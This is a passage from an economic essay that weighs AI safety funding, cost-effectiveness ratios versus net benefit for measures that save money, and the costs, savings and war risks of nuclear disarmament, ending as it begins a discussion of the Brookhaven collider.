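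Even a reliable count of research results would not show how much the research lowers the probability of extinction. An investigation of a break-in may reveal a flaw that developers then correct, but researchers do not know whether the correction affects that probability. Unlike astronomers who survey asteroids, they do not know what share of the dangers they have found. Methods that work on today's systems might also fail on much more capable ones. Research results are evidence that the work is feasible, but an analyst must still guess its effect on the probability of extinction.

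A break-even calculation at least shows how small an effect would justify the spending. If each American life is worth $14.1 million, the $1.8 billion expected to be spent in 2026 would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 2.7 million. If the risk is 1%, that means reducing it by one part in 27,000. As with the pandemic programmes, finding such a small reduction easy to believe is not evidence that the spending would achieve it.

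### Few researchers, and work with two effects

A tenfold increase in money would not produce ten times as much research straight away. In 2025 roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical research at AI safety organisations and another 500 on policy and related subjects, although these counts miss many people in universities and companies. Sharing $1.8 billion among those 1,100 people would give each $1.6 million a year, and sharing 1% of American GDP would give each about $280 million. Long before spending reached that level, funders would bid up salaries or fund projects they would once have turned down.

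The shortage of people may soon matter more than the shortage of money. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on those listings.

One reply is that money can relieve the shortage. It can pay for training, attract scientists from other fields and buy computing power, which safety researchers need in large amounts. AI systems may also take over some of the research, though people would then have to check work done by the kind of system they are worried about. Cotton-Barratt remarks that labour is less flexible than money, and since training takes years, this is a reason to begin early. For the same reason, an analyst should not use this year's return on a dollar to value a budget a hundred times as large.

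Safety work that makes AI more useful is harder to analyse, because it can also increase the risk. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also helped turn the models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. More reliable systems sell better, and the revenue pays for more powerful ones. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points through better safeguards but raises it by 0.0004 points because dangerous systems arrive before anyone is ready. The net reduction is 0.0006 points, so the programme costs two-thirds more per unit of risk removed than if only the first effect were counted. If the second effect were larger than the first, the programme would increase the risk, whatever it cost.

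Defenders of such work can answer that companies would have made many of the same improvements anyway, so the analyst should count only how much sooner they came because of the research. Funders can also favour projects with little commercial use, such as accident investigations. Faster progress also has benefits, which a full analysis would include. But each of these answers requires a forecast of how AI would develop with and without the research. Jones's model doesn't allow for one, and it assumes that more spending on safety can never increase the risk.

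## What happens to the arithmetic when a measure saves money?

Wulfsohn compared measures by their cost per unit of extinction risk removed. That works as long as every measure costs something. Suppose measure A saves $1 billion and lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, while measure B saves the same amount and lowers it by 0.1 points. B is clearly better, but A costs −$100 billion per percentage point and B costs −$10 billion, so an official who picks the lowest cost per point will choose A.

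The problem comes from dividing a measure's net cost by the protection it provides. More protection normally lowers this ratio, which counts as an improvement. But when a measure saves money, its net cost is negative, so more protection for the same saving raises the ratio towards zero. A money-saving measure can therefore get a better ratio by providing less protection.

Net benefit avoids this because the analyst adds the saving to the value of the protection instead of dividing one by the other. The table counts only Americans, for whom a reduction in extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points is worth about $480 billion at the official value of $14.1m per death avoided. It also includes three other measures.

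| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per percentage point | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$1 billion | 0.01 points | −$100 billion | $481 billion |
| B | −$1 billion | 0.1 points | −$10 billion | $4,801 billion |
| C | $1 billion | −0.01 points | −$100 billion | −$481 billion |
| D | −$1 billion | −0.01 points | $100 billion | −$479 billion |
| E | $1 billion | 0.01 points | $100 billion | $479 billion |

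Only the net benefit separates the good measures from the bad ones. A and C have the same ratio, although C wastes money and makes extinction more likely. D and E also have the same ratio, although E is an ordinary safety programme and D saves money by cancelling such a programme.

### Negative ratios in medicine

Health economists met this problem in the 1990s, because some treatments improve health and save money. Aaron Stinnett and John Mullahy raised it in a letter to the medical journal *JAMA* and proposed using net benefit instead of a cost-effectiveness ratio. Fryback, Siegel and colleagues (1997), in *The Negative Side of Cost-effectiveness Analysis-Reply*, agreed that a ratio is inappropriate when one treatment is both cheaper and more effective than the other. They also said that the term "net benefit" made the proposal sound like cost-benefit analysis.

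The resemblance is real. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* gives the formula as

net benefit = λ × ΔE − ΔC

where ΔE is the extra health that a treatment brings, ΔC is its extra cost, and λ (lambda) is the most that the health service will pay for a unit of health. Unlike a ratio, net benefit can't be calculated without a value for λ, though the analyst can show the result for several.

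In return, the net benefit remains meaningful when nobody is sure whether a measure helps. Imagine a $1 billion measure that might lower the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. Its ratio of cost to risk reduction is $10 trillion per point in the first case and −$10 trillion in the second, and it is undefined if the measure has no effect. At the American price, its net benefit only moves from $3.8 billion to −$5.8 billion. This was the letter's main point, since an uncertainty range around a ratio means little if it includes such jumps.

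Stinnett and Mullahy developed the idea in *Net Health Benefits*. In their version, the analyst divides the cost by λ and subtracts the result from the health gained, so the answer is in units of health. This may suit people who dislike seeing lives in dollars, but it ranks treatments in the same order as the dollar version and still requires a value for λ. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission*, an Australian trial of home-based care for heart patients, describes net benefit as the preferred measure when a ratio is negative. It sets λ at 50,000 Australian dollars for each year of life in full health.

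### Cutting emissions at a profit

Climate policy analysts were slower to notice this problem. Consultants and governments often rank ways of cutting emissions on a marginal abatement cost curve, a chart that orders them from lowest to highest cost per tonne of carbon. Many at the low end, such as insulation and efficient lighting, appear to save money.

*The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures* (Taylor, 2012) shows the problem by comparing two hypothetical houses, identical except that one is heated by gas and the other by electricity. Insulation saves the same amount of heat in each. Taylor assumes that the two fuels cost the same, so insulation also saves each household the same amount of money, about £15 per megawatt-hour. At the time, British electricity produced more than twice as much carbon as gas for the same heat, so insulating the electric house is clearly better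 for the climate. Yet the cost per tonne of carbon avoided is −£124 for the electric house and −£297 for the gas house, so the gas house ranks first. A third house with almost carbon-free heating would rank higher still, even though insulating it would hardly reduce emissions.

When a measure saves money, the arithmetic can mislead governments. Levihn's *On the problem of optimizing through least cost per unit* cites a 2009 study that concluded it was more efficient to cut emissions in low-carbon economies such as Sweden than in high-carbon ones such as Poland. Levihn argues that the data supported the opposite conclusion.

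An engineer named Wallis had pointed out the problem in 1992, in a debate with Tim Jackson, who had drawn some of the first such curves. Jackson answered that the ranking was right, because reaching a given target with the top-ranked measures takes more of them and so saves more money. He had a point, since ten copies of measure A would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk and save $10 billion, whereas B removes the same amount and saves only $1 billion. But the supply of each measure is limited, as Levihn replies, because a country can insulate each house, or scrap each missile, only once.

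Few people took up the question again until Taylor did, perhaps because the errors were often small. Electricity cost about four times as much as gas, so the measures that saved the most carbon usually saved the most money too, and the ratio ranked them correctly. When he re-ranked ten profitable measures from his own earlier work, only three changed places. There is no reason to expect the ratio to work as well for extinction, because the money a measure saves is a poor guide to how much risk it removes.

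Taylor considered ranking measures by net benefit, which would mean pricing carbon and adding the value of the carbon saved to the money saved. He rejected this because investors and environmentalists would never agree on the price. He also argued that no other single number could both improve whenever a measure saved more money or more carbon and satisfy people who cared about only one of the two. He instead proposed ranking first every measure that no other measure beats on either money or carbon while at least matching it on the other, then removing those measures and repeating the process with the rest. This puts B above A without a carbon price. Levihn objects that this method works badly when carrying out one measure changes what another would achieve.

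Some choices remain open even when every option saves money. Suppose a government has the staff to negotiate only one of two treaties. One would save $5 billion and remove 0.01 percentage points of risk, and the other would save $1 billion and remove 0.02 points. Neither is better on both counts. The second is the better choice if the extra 0.01 points are worth more than the $4 billion in forgone savings, or about $118,000 per American death avoided. Even the low official estimate of the value of a life is $6.6 million, so people who disagree widely about that value can still agree on which treaty to negotiate. Taylor's objection to a common price matters only when the break-even price falls within the range that people dispute.

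### When the value of survival does not matter

If a measure saves money, lowers the risk of extinction and has no other cost, its net benefit is positive whether a life is worth $14.1m, $3m or nothing. Economists call such a measure dominant. An analyst can show that the net benefit is positive without choosing a discount rate for lives, counting future generations or deciding whether to include foreigners.

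In *Economic evaluation*, Abbott, Wilson and colleagues (2022) call a dominant health care treatment the "no brainer" choice, though they note that it might make health less equal. They also explain that whether a treatment saves money depends on whose costs the analyst counts. An insurer counts what it pays doctors, but an analyst who takes society's view also counts the work that relatives miss while looking after a patient. Sending patients home early may therefore save a hospital money and still cost society more than it saves.

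The same applies to any government saving, because a budget leaves out losses such as weaker security or an abandoned experiment. If H is the total of these missing costs, the measure is worth taking when

H < money saved + value of the risk removed

Measure A is clearly worthwhile if the missing costs, H, are below $1 billion, because the saving alone covers them. Above that, the analyst has to put a value on survival again, and on the American figures A remains worthwhile until H reaches $481 billion. The saving accounts for only $1 billion of this limit, which would still be $479 billion if A cost $1 billion instead of saving it. Whether A saves or costs money therefore changes the sign of the ratio, but it matters far less to the decision than the size of H and the effect on risk.

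### Why has nobody taken it already?

A measure that saves money and makes everyone safer ought to be popular, so if a government has gone decades without adopting one, an analyst should suspect that the calculation leaves something out. Economists have long argued about this in the case of energy.

In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey claimed that the United States could invest $520 billion in energy efficiency by 2020 and save more than $1.2 trillion. Allcott and Greenstone (2012), in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, compared such claims to saying the ground is littered with $20 bills that nobody has picked up. They found that people miss some profitable investments, partly because they lack information, but that the losses are much smaller than engineers' calculations suggest. They also warned that much of the evidence was poor. ACEEE, an American group that promotes energy efficiency,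 objected in *Is There an Efficiency Gap?* that they were judging policies against perfect markets, which do not exist, and that efficiency standards can be very cost-effective.

Later studies of home improvements mostly supported the sceptics. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs*, Allcott and Greenstone (2017) studied two programmes in Wisconsin, using energy bills and an experiment with 102,000 households. The households achieved only 68% of the predicted energy savings, and seven earlier studies had found an average of 55%. Even with the benefits of cleaner air and a more stable climate included, the programmes returned 88 cents for each dollar of cost. In Michigan, according to a University of Chicago summary of a study of about 30,000 households, the predicted savings were more than three times the actual ones, and the work cost about twice what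 it saved.

McKinsey's national claim covered far more than home improvements, but applying the same shortfalls to it gives some idea of how robust it was. If actual savings were 55% of the prediction, they would be about $660 billion, still more than the $520 billion investment. If they were a third of the prediction, as in Michigan, they would be $400 billion, which is less than the investment.

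The arithmetic can also leave out benefits. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025) found that in Britain, households that spend a large share of their income on energy reduced their gas use only modestly after improvements. They may have used the better insulation to keep their homes warmer, a benefit that does not appear on their bills. However, the researchers did not measure indoor temperatures, and the Michigan study found no sign that homes had become significantly warmer.

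Apart from hidden costs and exaggerated savings, people may pass up a saving because most of it would go to others. In a rented house, the landlord usually pays for insulation and the tenant gets the lower bills. A similar problem arises when public spending benefits a few people. Suppose that cancelling a weapons programme would save US taxpayers $1 billion and leave 5,000 employees $40,000 worse off each. The analyst should subtract the employees' $200 million loss, which leaves the country with a net gain of $800 million. But the employees have a strong reason to fight the cancellation, while the average American would save about $3 and may never hear of it.

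Externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides, can also block a measure, as when a company refuses to do something that would save money for society as a whole. A company might lose $300m by abandoning a dangerous line of research, for example, while the government saves $1 billion in subsidies and everyone else becomes safer. Allcott and Greenstone distinguish externalities from missed savings. An externality cannot explain why people turn down a gain of their own, since someone who cares nothing about the climate would still insulate their house if it really saved them money.

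Two rival countries that don't trust each other might both be richer and safer if both gave up a weapon, but neither may want to disarm alone for fear that the other would cheat. The analyst's sum for joint disarmament can be correct and still be of little use to either government, because neither can choose joint disarmament by itself.

So the fact that a money-saving measure hasn't been adopted is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. If the measure has hidden costs, its net benefit is smaller and may be negative. If the obstacle is a small group with much to lose, or a company that ignores the public's safety, the measure is still worth taking, and officials have to overcome the opposition, perhaps by compensating the losers. If the obstacle is distrust, they have to appraise what their own government can do, including any inspections that would make an agreement credible.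 Hidden costs are also a more likely explanation for businesses than for governments, because a firm that ignores an easy saving may lose customers to a rival that takes it, while a defence ministry has no rival for its budget.

### What did Wulfsohn mean?

Wulfsohn could have meant cost-effectiveness ratios when he claimed that cost-benefit analysis applies "more readily" to measures that consist of spending. If so, he was right about the ratios, which put measure A ahead of measure B, but wrong about cost-benefit analysis, which ranks the two correctly.

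He could also have meant that the budget figure is misleading because it leaves out the main drawbacks of these measures, which have no price. Disarmament may leave a country less secure, and a promise not to race may delay a valuable technology or let someone who breaks the promise take the lead. This is a much better reason for his claim, but he does not give it, and it is hard to reconcile with his description of such measures as not costly to society as a whole.

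The argument also does not separate spending from saving as neatly as he did. Geoengineering is cheap to buy, but its worst potential harms are side effects that no budget includes. Some costs that appear in no budget can still be estimated. AI Impacts measured the cost of emission cuts as the income the world would give up, $32–64 trillion in present value up to 2100, most of which would never pass through a treasury. Economists could estimate it because they have models of how energy prices affect output, and because the goods people would give up have market prices. A country's confidence that its neighbours will not attack it has no market price, which makes its loss harder to estimate.

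## Does nuclear disarmament save money?

Wulfsohn gave nuclear disarmament as the example of a measure that makes extinction less likely and also saves money. The nine countries with nuclear weapons spent about $119 billion on them in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to *Premeditated* (2026), an annual count by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight countries together. China came second with $13.5 billion and Britain third with $12.6 billion.

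ICAN campaigns for a ban on nuclear weapons, and some of its numbers are rough. China publishes no reliable figure, so ICAN assumes that 4% of China's military spending goes to nuclear weapons. The American total combines $20 billion that Congress allocated for warheads with $49.2 billion that the Pentagon requested for missiles, submarines and bombers, so most of it is requested rather than recorded spending. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, estimated a similar $65.9 billion for 2025.

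The campaigners add that the 2025 total would fund the United Nations' regular budget for 32 years, and that three years of nuclear spending could have ended world hunger. These comparisons illustrate what people give up to pay for the weapons. An analyst who counts the $119 billion as a saving can't also count the hunger relief, because governments can spend the money only once.

### Savings compared with what?

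Estimating what disarmament would save requires a forecast of what governments would otherwise spend. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the cost of current American plans at $946 billion over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. That is 25% more than CBO estimated two years earlier. The total includes $129 billion for the cost overruns that are usual in such programmes, but excludes a large recent increase in the cost of Sentinel, a new land-based missile.

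The saving also depends on when disarmament happens. Of the $817 billion that CBO (2025) expects before overruns, $460 billion is for modernisation, including new submarines, missiles and bombers. Once a country has bought these, disarming saves only their upkeep, not the purchase price. CBO's earlier *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* projected yearly costs of about $50 billion in the early 2030s, falling to about $30 billion in the 2040s, in 2017 prices.

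Giving up part of an arsenal saves little. In the same study, CBO looked at nine ways to cut or delay a 30-year programme costing $1.2 trillion. Reducing the number of deployed warheads by about a third, from 1,550 to 1,000, would have saved between $66 billion and $139 billion, or 5–11% of the total. About 36% of the money goes to laboratories and command systems, which CBO assumed would cost the same however many weapons they supported. Nearly all of the saving would therefore come from giving up the last 1,000 warheads, which a government is least willing to lose.

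### New START

A treaty can also save money by preventing an expansion. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. When the treaty was about to expire, CBO's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020) estimated what the Pentagon would pay to expand its forces to the higher limits in earlier treaties.

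| Deployed warheads | Main method | One-time cost | Extra cost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 | Existing plans | None | None |
| 3,000–3,500 | More warheads on each missile | $0.1 billion | None |
| 3,000 | More missiles, submarines and bombers | $114–172 billion | $3–8 billion |
| 6,000 | More warheads on each missile, and some new missiles, submarines and bombers | $88–149 billion | $4–10 billion |
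| 6,000 | Many more missiles, submarines and bombers | $410–439 billion | $24–28 billion |

These figures are in 2020 prices and exclude the Energy Department's costs for any new warheads. The treaty saved the United States nothing on weapons if the country would never have expanded its forces, and more than $400 billion if it would have chosen the most expensive expansion. If an analyst gives that expansion a 1 in 10 chance and expects no costly expansion otherwise, the treaty saves about $44 billion on average, or $30 billion if the spending is 20 years away and discounted at 2% a year. That result depends almost entirely on the 1 in 10 chance, which is a guess about what future presidents would decide.

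The United States and Russia extended New START once, until 5 February 2026, and then let it lapse. Russia had already suspended inspections during its war in Ukraine. President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but President Trump gave no formal reply, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was being violated, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). He wants an agreement that includes China, which refuses because it has about 600 warheads while the other two have around 4,000 each.

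Two days after New START ended, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months had passed, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the United States and Russia as living without any arms control, with Washington unwilling to discuss Moscow's offer. The Trump administration had begun a review of its nuclear programme in March. One of the review's main subjects is a larger and more varied arsenal, according to *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article.

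Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on limiting weapons (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The baseline for a new treaty is therefore a world in which each side is free to expand its arsenal. Experts told Reuters that each could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. This expansion would cost little at first, since the United States can add warheads to missiles it already has. A treaty that prevented the expansion would hardly affect the budget, so governments would have to justify it by its effect on the danger of war.

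### What it costs to disarm

Taking warheads apart is fairly cheap. The United States spent about $56 million dismantling 69 of them in the 2023 budget year, or roughly $800,000 each. At that price, dismantling all 5,042 warheads that ICAN attributes to the country would cost about $4 billion. It would take 73 years at the 2023 pace, but the country dismantled more than 1,000 warheads in most years of the 1990s.

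Disposing of the plutonium costs more. In 2018 the Energy Department estimated that diluting and burying 34 tonnes, enough for several thousand warheads, would cost about $20 billion. It had abandoned an earlier plan to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel because finishing that project would have cost about $49 billion.

A country may also have to pay to dismantle other countries' weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons there under the Nunn-Lugar programme. The Pentagon spent roughly $8 billion on the programme over two decades, which deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and also covered work on chemical and biological weapons. In a separate deal, Russia earned about $17 billion by selling uranium from some 20,000 dismantled warheads as fuel for American power stations. Unlike aid, that payment bought fuel the power stations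 needed anyway.

Inspections cost little compared with military spending. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, spends roughly €150 million of its regular budget on verification each year. Inspecting a world without nuclear weapons would be harder because a few hidden warheads might determine the outcome of a war. The table therefore includes ten times that budget, and twice the cost of the Nunn–Lugar programme.

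| Complete American disarmament | Over ten years |
|---|---|
| Planned spending that would stop | $946 billion |
| Early-warning systems that the country would probably keep | −$78 billion |
| Dismantling warheads | −$4 billion |
| Disposing of plutonium | −$20 billion |
| Inspections | −$17 billion |
| Aid to other countries | −$16 billion |
| **Left before buying other forces** | **$811 billion** |

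This is an upper limit, since no government could stop the whole programme immediately. The laboratories would have to stay open while people dismantled the warheads, and the Pentagon would owe money on cancelled contracts.

The cost of destroying America's chemical weapons is a reason for caution about such estimates. When Congress ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile in 1985, the Army expected the work to cost $1.7 billion and end by 1994. It ended in July 2023 and cost about $40 billion, at least eight times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation. Many people living near the sites opposed burning the chemicals, so engineers had to develop other methods at some of them. The government also built a separate plant at each storage site, partly because moving the weapons was too dangerous.

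Disarmament would still save money if dismantling nuclear warheads and disposing of their plutonium went as badly as the destruction of chemical weapons and cost eight times the estimate. The bill would rise from $24 billion to about $190 billion, less than three years of American nuclear spending at the 2025 rate. However, the comparison with chemical weapons fails in another respect, because American officers saw little military use for an ageing stock of nerve gas. Destroying it cost money but hardly reduced security.

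Spending on conventional forces could easily use up the rest of the saving. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s partly because they cost less than matching the Soviet Union's army. The United States now spends about $885 billion a year on its military apart from nuclear weapons. Raising that by 9% to make up for the lost weapons would use up the whole $811 billion. The country might not need such an increase, especially if its rivals disarmed too, but an analyst can't estimate how much it would need without first deciding what the nuclear weapons had accomplished.

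### Putting a price on deterrence

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, the threat of retaliation meant to discourage an attack. Deterrence has no market price, but an analyst can ask how large a change in the danger would be worth as much as the money at stake.

At $10 million per death avoided, the $69.2 billion that the United States spent in 2025 is equivalent to avoiding 6,920 deaths. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans. If disarmament raised the chance of such a war by 0.007 percentage points a year, it would cause about 7,000 more deaths a year on average, which would cancel the entire saving. At the official $14.1 million per death avoided, a rise of 0.005 points would be enough.

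A rise of 0.007 percentage points in the yearly chance of nuclear war would cancel the saving. That is about one extra war every 14,000 years, a change nobody could detect. The 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war are weak evidence about the risk. Even with a yearly chance of 3.6%, hundreds of times larger than that rise, the world would have had a 1 in 20 chance of getting through those years without one.

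By the same calculation, if disarmament lowered the yearly chance of war by 0.007 points, its benefit would be twice the saving. Whether disarmament makes war more or less likely therefore matters far more than the saving, unless its effect on war is extremely small.

It is also hard to know whether smaller steps would raise or lower the chance of war. CBO estimates that giving up land-based missiles would save $120 billion over 30 years, or $4 billion a year. A rise of 1 in 250,000 in the yearly chance of war would cancel that saving. Some analysts think giving up the missiles would weaken deterrence, since an enemy would have far fewer targets to destroy in a surprise attack. Others think submarines are enough because some would survive any attack and could retaliate. Critics of the missiles add that a president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch them on a warning that could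 be false.

Analysts disagree in a similar way about taking nuclear weapons off bombers, which would leave the United States less able to make a limited nuclear strike. Some consider this a serious loss, while others consider it an advantage because a limited strike could lead to an all-out war.

### How likely is a nuclear war?

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) that the chance of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis leading to world war was between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. He multiplied the frequency of events that could start such a crisis by the chances of each further step towards war. Luisa Rodriguez, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, averaged several forecasts and expert surveys in 2019 and put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year.

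For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) asked nuclear experts and people with a good record in forecasting tournaments how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The typical expert answered 5%, or about 0.24% a year, and the typical forecaster answered 1%, or about 0.05% a year.

The table compares these estimates with the 0.007 points that would cancel the saving. The last column gives the benefit if disarmament removed the danger completely, again assuming $10m per life and a war that kills 100 million Americans.

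| Estimate | Chance each year | Relative increase that cancels the saving | Yearly benefit of removing the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, low | 0.02% | 35% | $0.2 trillion |
| Forecasters | 0.05% | 14% | $0.5 trillion |
| Nuclear experts | 0.24% | 3% | $2.4 trillion |
| Rodriguez | 0.38% | 2% | $3.8 trillion |
| Hellman, high | 0.5% | 1% | $5 trillion |

The benefits in some rows are too high because the estimates cover different events. Rodriguez's estimate includes exchanges that might stop after a few explosions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's includes wars that never reach America. But even in the first row, removing the danger is worth nearly three times the yearly saving, and in the third row it is worth about 35 times the saving.

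Counting deaths in the rest of the world makes the possible loss even larger. A team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. At $3m per life, the $119 billion spent by all nine nuclear-armed countries is equivalent to about 40,000 lives. If disarmament raised the yearly chance of such a war by 1 in 126,000, the expected deaths would cancel the saving.

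In a 2022 tournament, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical skilled forecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100 and a 0.07% chance that it would kill everyone. Nuclear specialists gave 8% and 0.55%. As with asteroids, an analyst who counts only the avoided extinction leaves out much of the benefit.

### Could the weapons be preventing a worse loss?

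Supporters of deterrence think nuclear weapons have prevented another world war. Kenneth Waltz, a scholar of international relations, argued in 1981 that leaders who expect nuclear retaliation avoid wars they might otherwise risk. John Mueller replied in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to keep the great powers from fighting another. Both accounts fit what happened, and we cannot rerun the twentieth century without nuclear weapons to test them.

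Deterrence could still save more lives than it risks if it prevented enough conventional wars. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people worldwide. If the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people is 0.24%, the expected toll is 12 million deaths a year. To make up for that, nuclear weapons would have to prevent a war on the scale of the Second World War about once every six years. With Hellman's lowest figure of 0.02%, they would have to prevent one about every 70 years, which is easier to believe.

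This comparison assumes that disarmament would remove the nuclear danger completely. It might not, because people would still know how to build the weapons. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of deterrence, argued in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that disarmed countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly. In a crisis, each might race to finish first, and the winner would have a strong reason to attack. If he is right, nuclear war could be more likely in a disarmed world than it is now, though the first attacks would involve fewer weapons.

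### Disarming alone

The philosopher Douglas Lackey applied expected value to these questions in *Missiles and Morals* (1982). He compared three possible US policies towards the Soviet Union: seeking nuclear superiority, keeping roughly equal forces, and giving up nuclear weapons whatever the Soviets did. He judged roughly how likely each was to lead to a one-sided nuclear strike, an all-out nuclear war, Soviet aggression and very high military spending.

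Lackey accepted that a disarmed United States would face more Soviet aggression. But the two countries could not have an all-out nuclear war if only one had nuclear weapons, and he considered such a war so much worse than the other outcomes that disarmament had the best expected value. The savings also favoured disarmament, but his argument didn't depend on them.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the argument works.

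| | Keep the weapons | Disarm alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear attack each year | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Americans killed in an attack | 100 million | 10 million |
| Expected American deaths each year | 100,000 | 50,000 |

An attack is five times as likely after disarmament, but it kills a tenth as many people because the attacker has no enemy missiles to destroy and can stop when the victim surrenders. Disarmament therefore halves the expected deaths. The $69.2 billion saved would be worth another 6,920 lives a year, which hardly changes the comparison. Counting foreign deaths would strengthen Lackey's case, since American missiles would no longer kill anyone.

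Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, replied in *Doubts About Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament* (1983) that giving up the weapons unilaterally would be more dangerous than Lackey supposed. In the example, the result changes if the chance of attack after disarmament is above 1% a year. The United States used nuclear weapons in 1945 against a country that could not retaliate with its own.

A second possible loss is political freedom. Suppose disarmament also adds a 0.1% chance each year that a foreign power will permanently dominate the country. With 340 million Americans, that is equivalent to an average of 340,000 people losing their freedom each year. If people consider life under foreign domination at least 15% as bad as death, this loss outweighs the 50,000 deaths avoided, and disarmament fails the test. Many would put the figure higher than 15%, but others would think almost any government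 is better than a nuclear war.

In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), Kavka also proposed a different rule for cases where every option might end in disaster and nobody has reliable probabilities, though people can say which disaster is more likely. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest chance of disaster. He thought Soviet attack or domination after American disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so his rule favoured keeping the weapons.

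In the example, Kavka's rule favours keeping nuclear weapons, because the chance of disaster is then 0.1% instead of 0.5%, although that disaster would kill ten times as many people. Maximin favours disarmament, because its worst result is 10 million deaths instead of 100 million. Expected value also favours disarmament, but that result depends on the numbers chosen. Kavka meant his rule for disasters of broadly similar size. Treating the disasters as similar is defensible when the alternatives are a terrible war and lasting tyranny, but harder to defend if the war might kill everyone.

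The saving is less certain when one country disarms alone. American nuclear weapons also protect allies such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, which might build their own if that protection ended. Five new arsenals at Britain's yearly cost would come to $63 billion a year, nearly as much as the United States would save. American taxpayers would still be better off, but the world would save almost nothing, and more countries would be able to start a nuclear war.

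### Disarming together

The political scientist Russell Hardin answered Lackey in the same year as Kavka. *Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament* (1983) treats disarmament by both sides as a separate choice from unilateral disarmament, with its own risks. A country that disarms along with its rival faces an armed enemy only if the rival cheats. Both countries save money, and their allies have less reason to build arsenals of their own.

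Arguments for one kind of disarmament therefore don't necessarily support the other. Someone may accept all of Kavka's objections to disarming alone and still favour a treaty. A large estimated benefit from mutual disarmament also doesn't show that a government should disarm alone, since the two countries may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by keeping its weapons whatever the other does.

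Some steps fall between the two. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, without waiting for a treaty. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts about a week later. Bush risked little, because the United States kept thousands of long-range weapons. He also avoided years of negotiation. But neither side had agreed to inspections, so American officials could never confirm that Moscow had kept all its promises.

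New START was stronger in this respect. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required each country to tell the other twice a year how many missiles and bombers it had and where it kept them (CBO, 2020). This information could save money, because a government that knows what its rival has doesn't need to buy weapons to counter forces the rival might not have. It may also reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding.

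Inspections would be worth paying for even if they reduced the risk of war only slightly. Ten times the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification budget is about $1.7 billion a year, equivalent to 170 lives at $10 million each. The United States could pay all of this and break even if inspections lowered the yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million Americans by 1 in 590,000. Governments have resisted inspections more often to protect military secrets than to save money, and a country that keeps only a few weapons has the most to lose if its rivals learn where they are.

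## What does it cost to refrain from a dangerous experiment or technology?

Some dangers depend on a single decision, unlike those that require a disarmament treaty, which is worth little if the other side cheats. If only one laboratory or government is able to run a dangerous experiment, it can remove the danger by declining. Declining also saves the money the experiment would have cost, but people lose whatever they would have gained from the results. An analyst compares this forgone benefit with the money saved plus the value of the risk removed. The analyst can take the savings from a budget but has to estimate the forgone benefit, because it depends on what somebody might discover.

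### The Brookhaven collider

In 2000 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory began smashing gold nuclei together in the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people had worried that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would turn any nucleus it touched into more of itself. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), the reaction could continue until the Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across. Most physicists considered this all but impossible, and a committee appointed by the laboratory concluded that the collider was safe.

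Richard Posner, the American judge, tested whether the collider was worth the risk in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, rewrote Posner's balance sheet as an equation with these terms:

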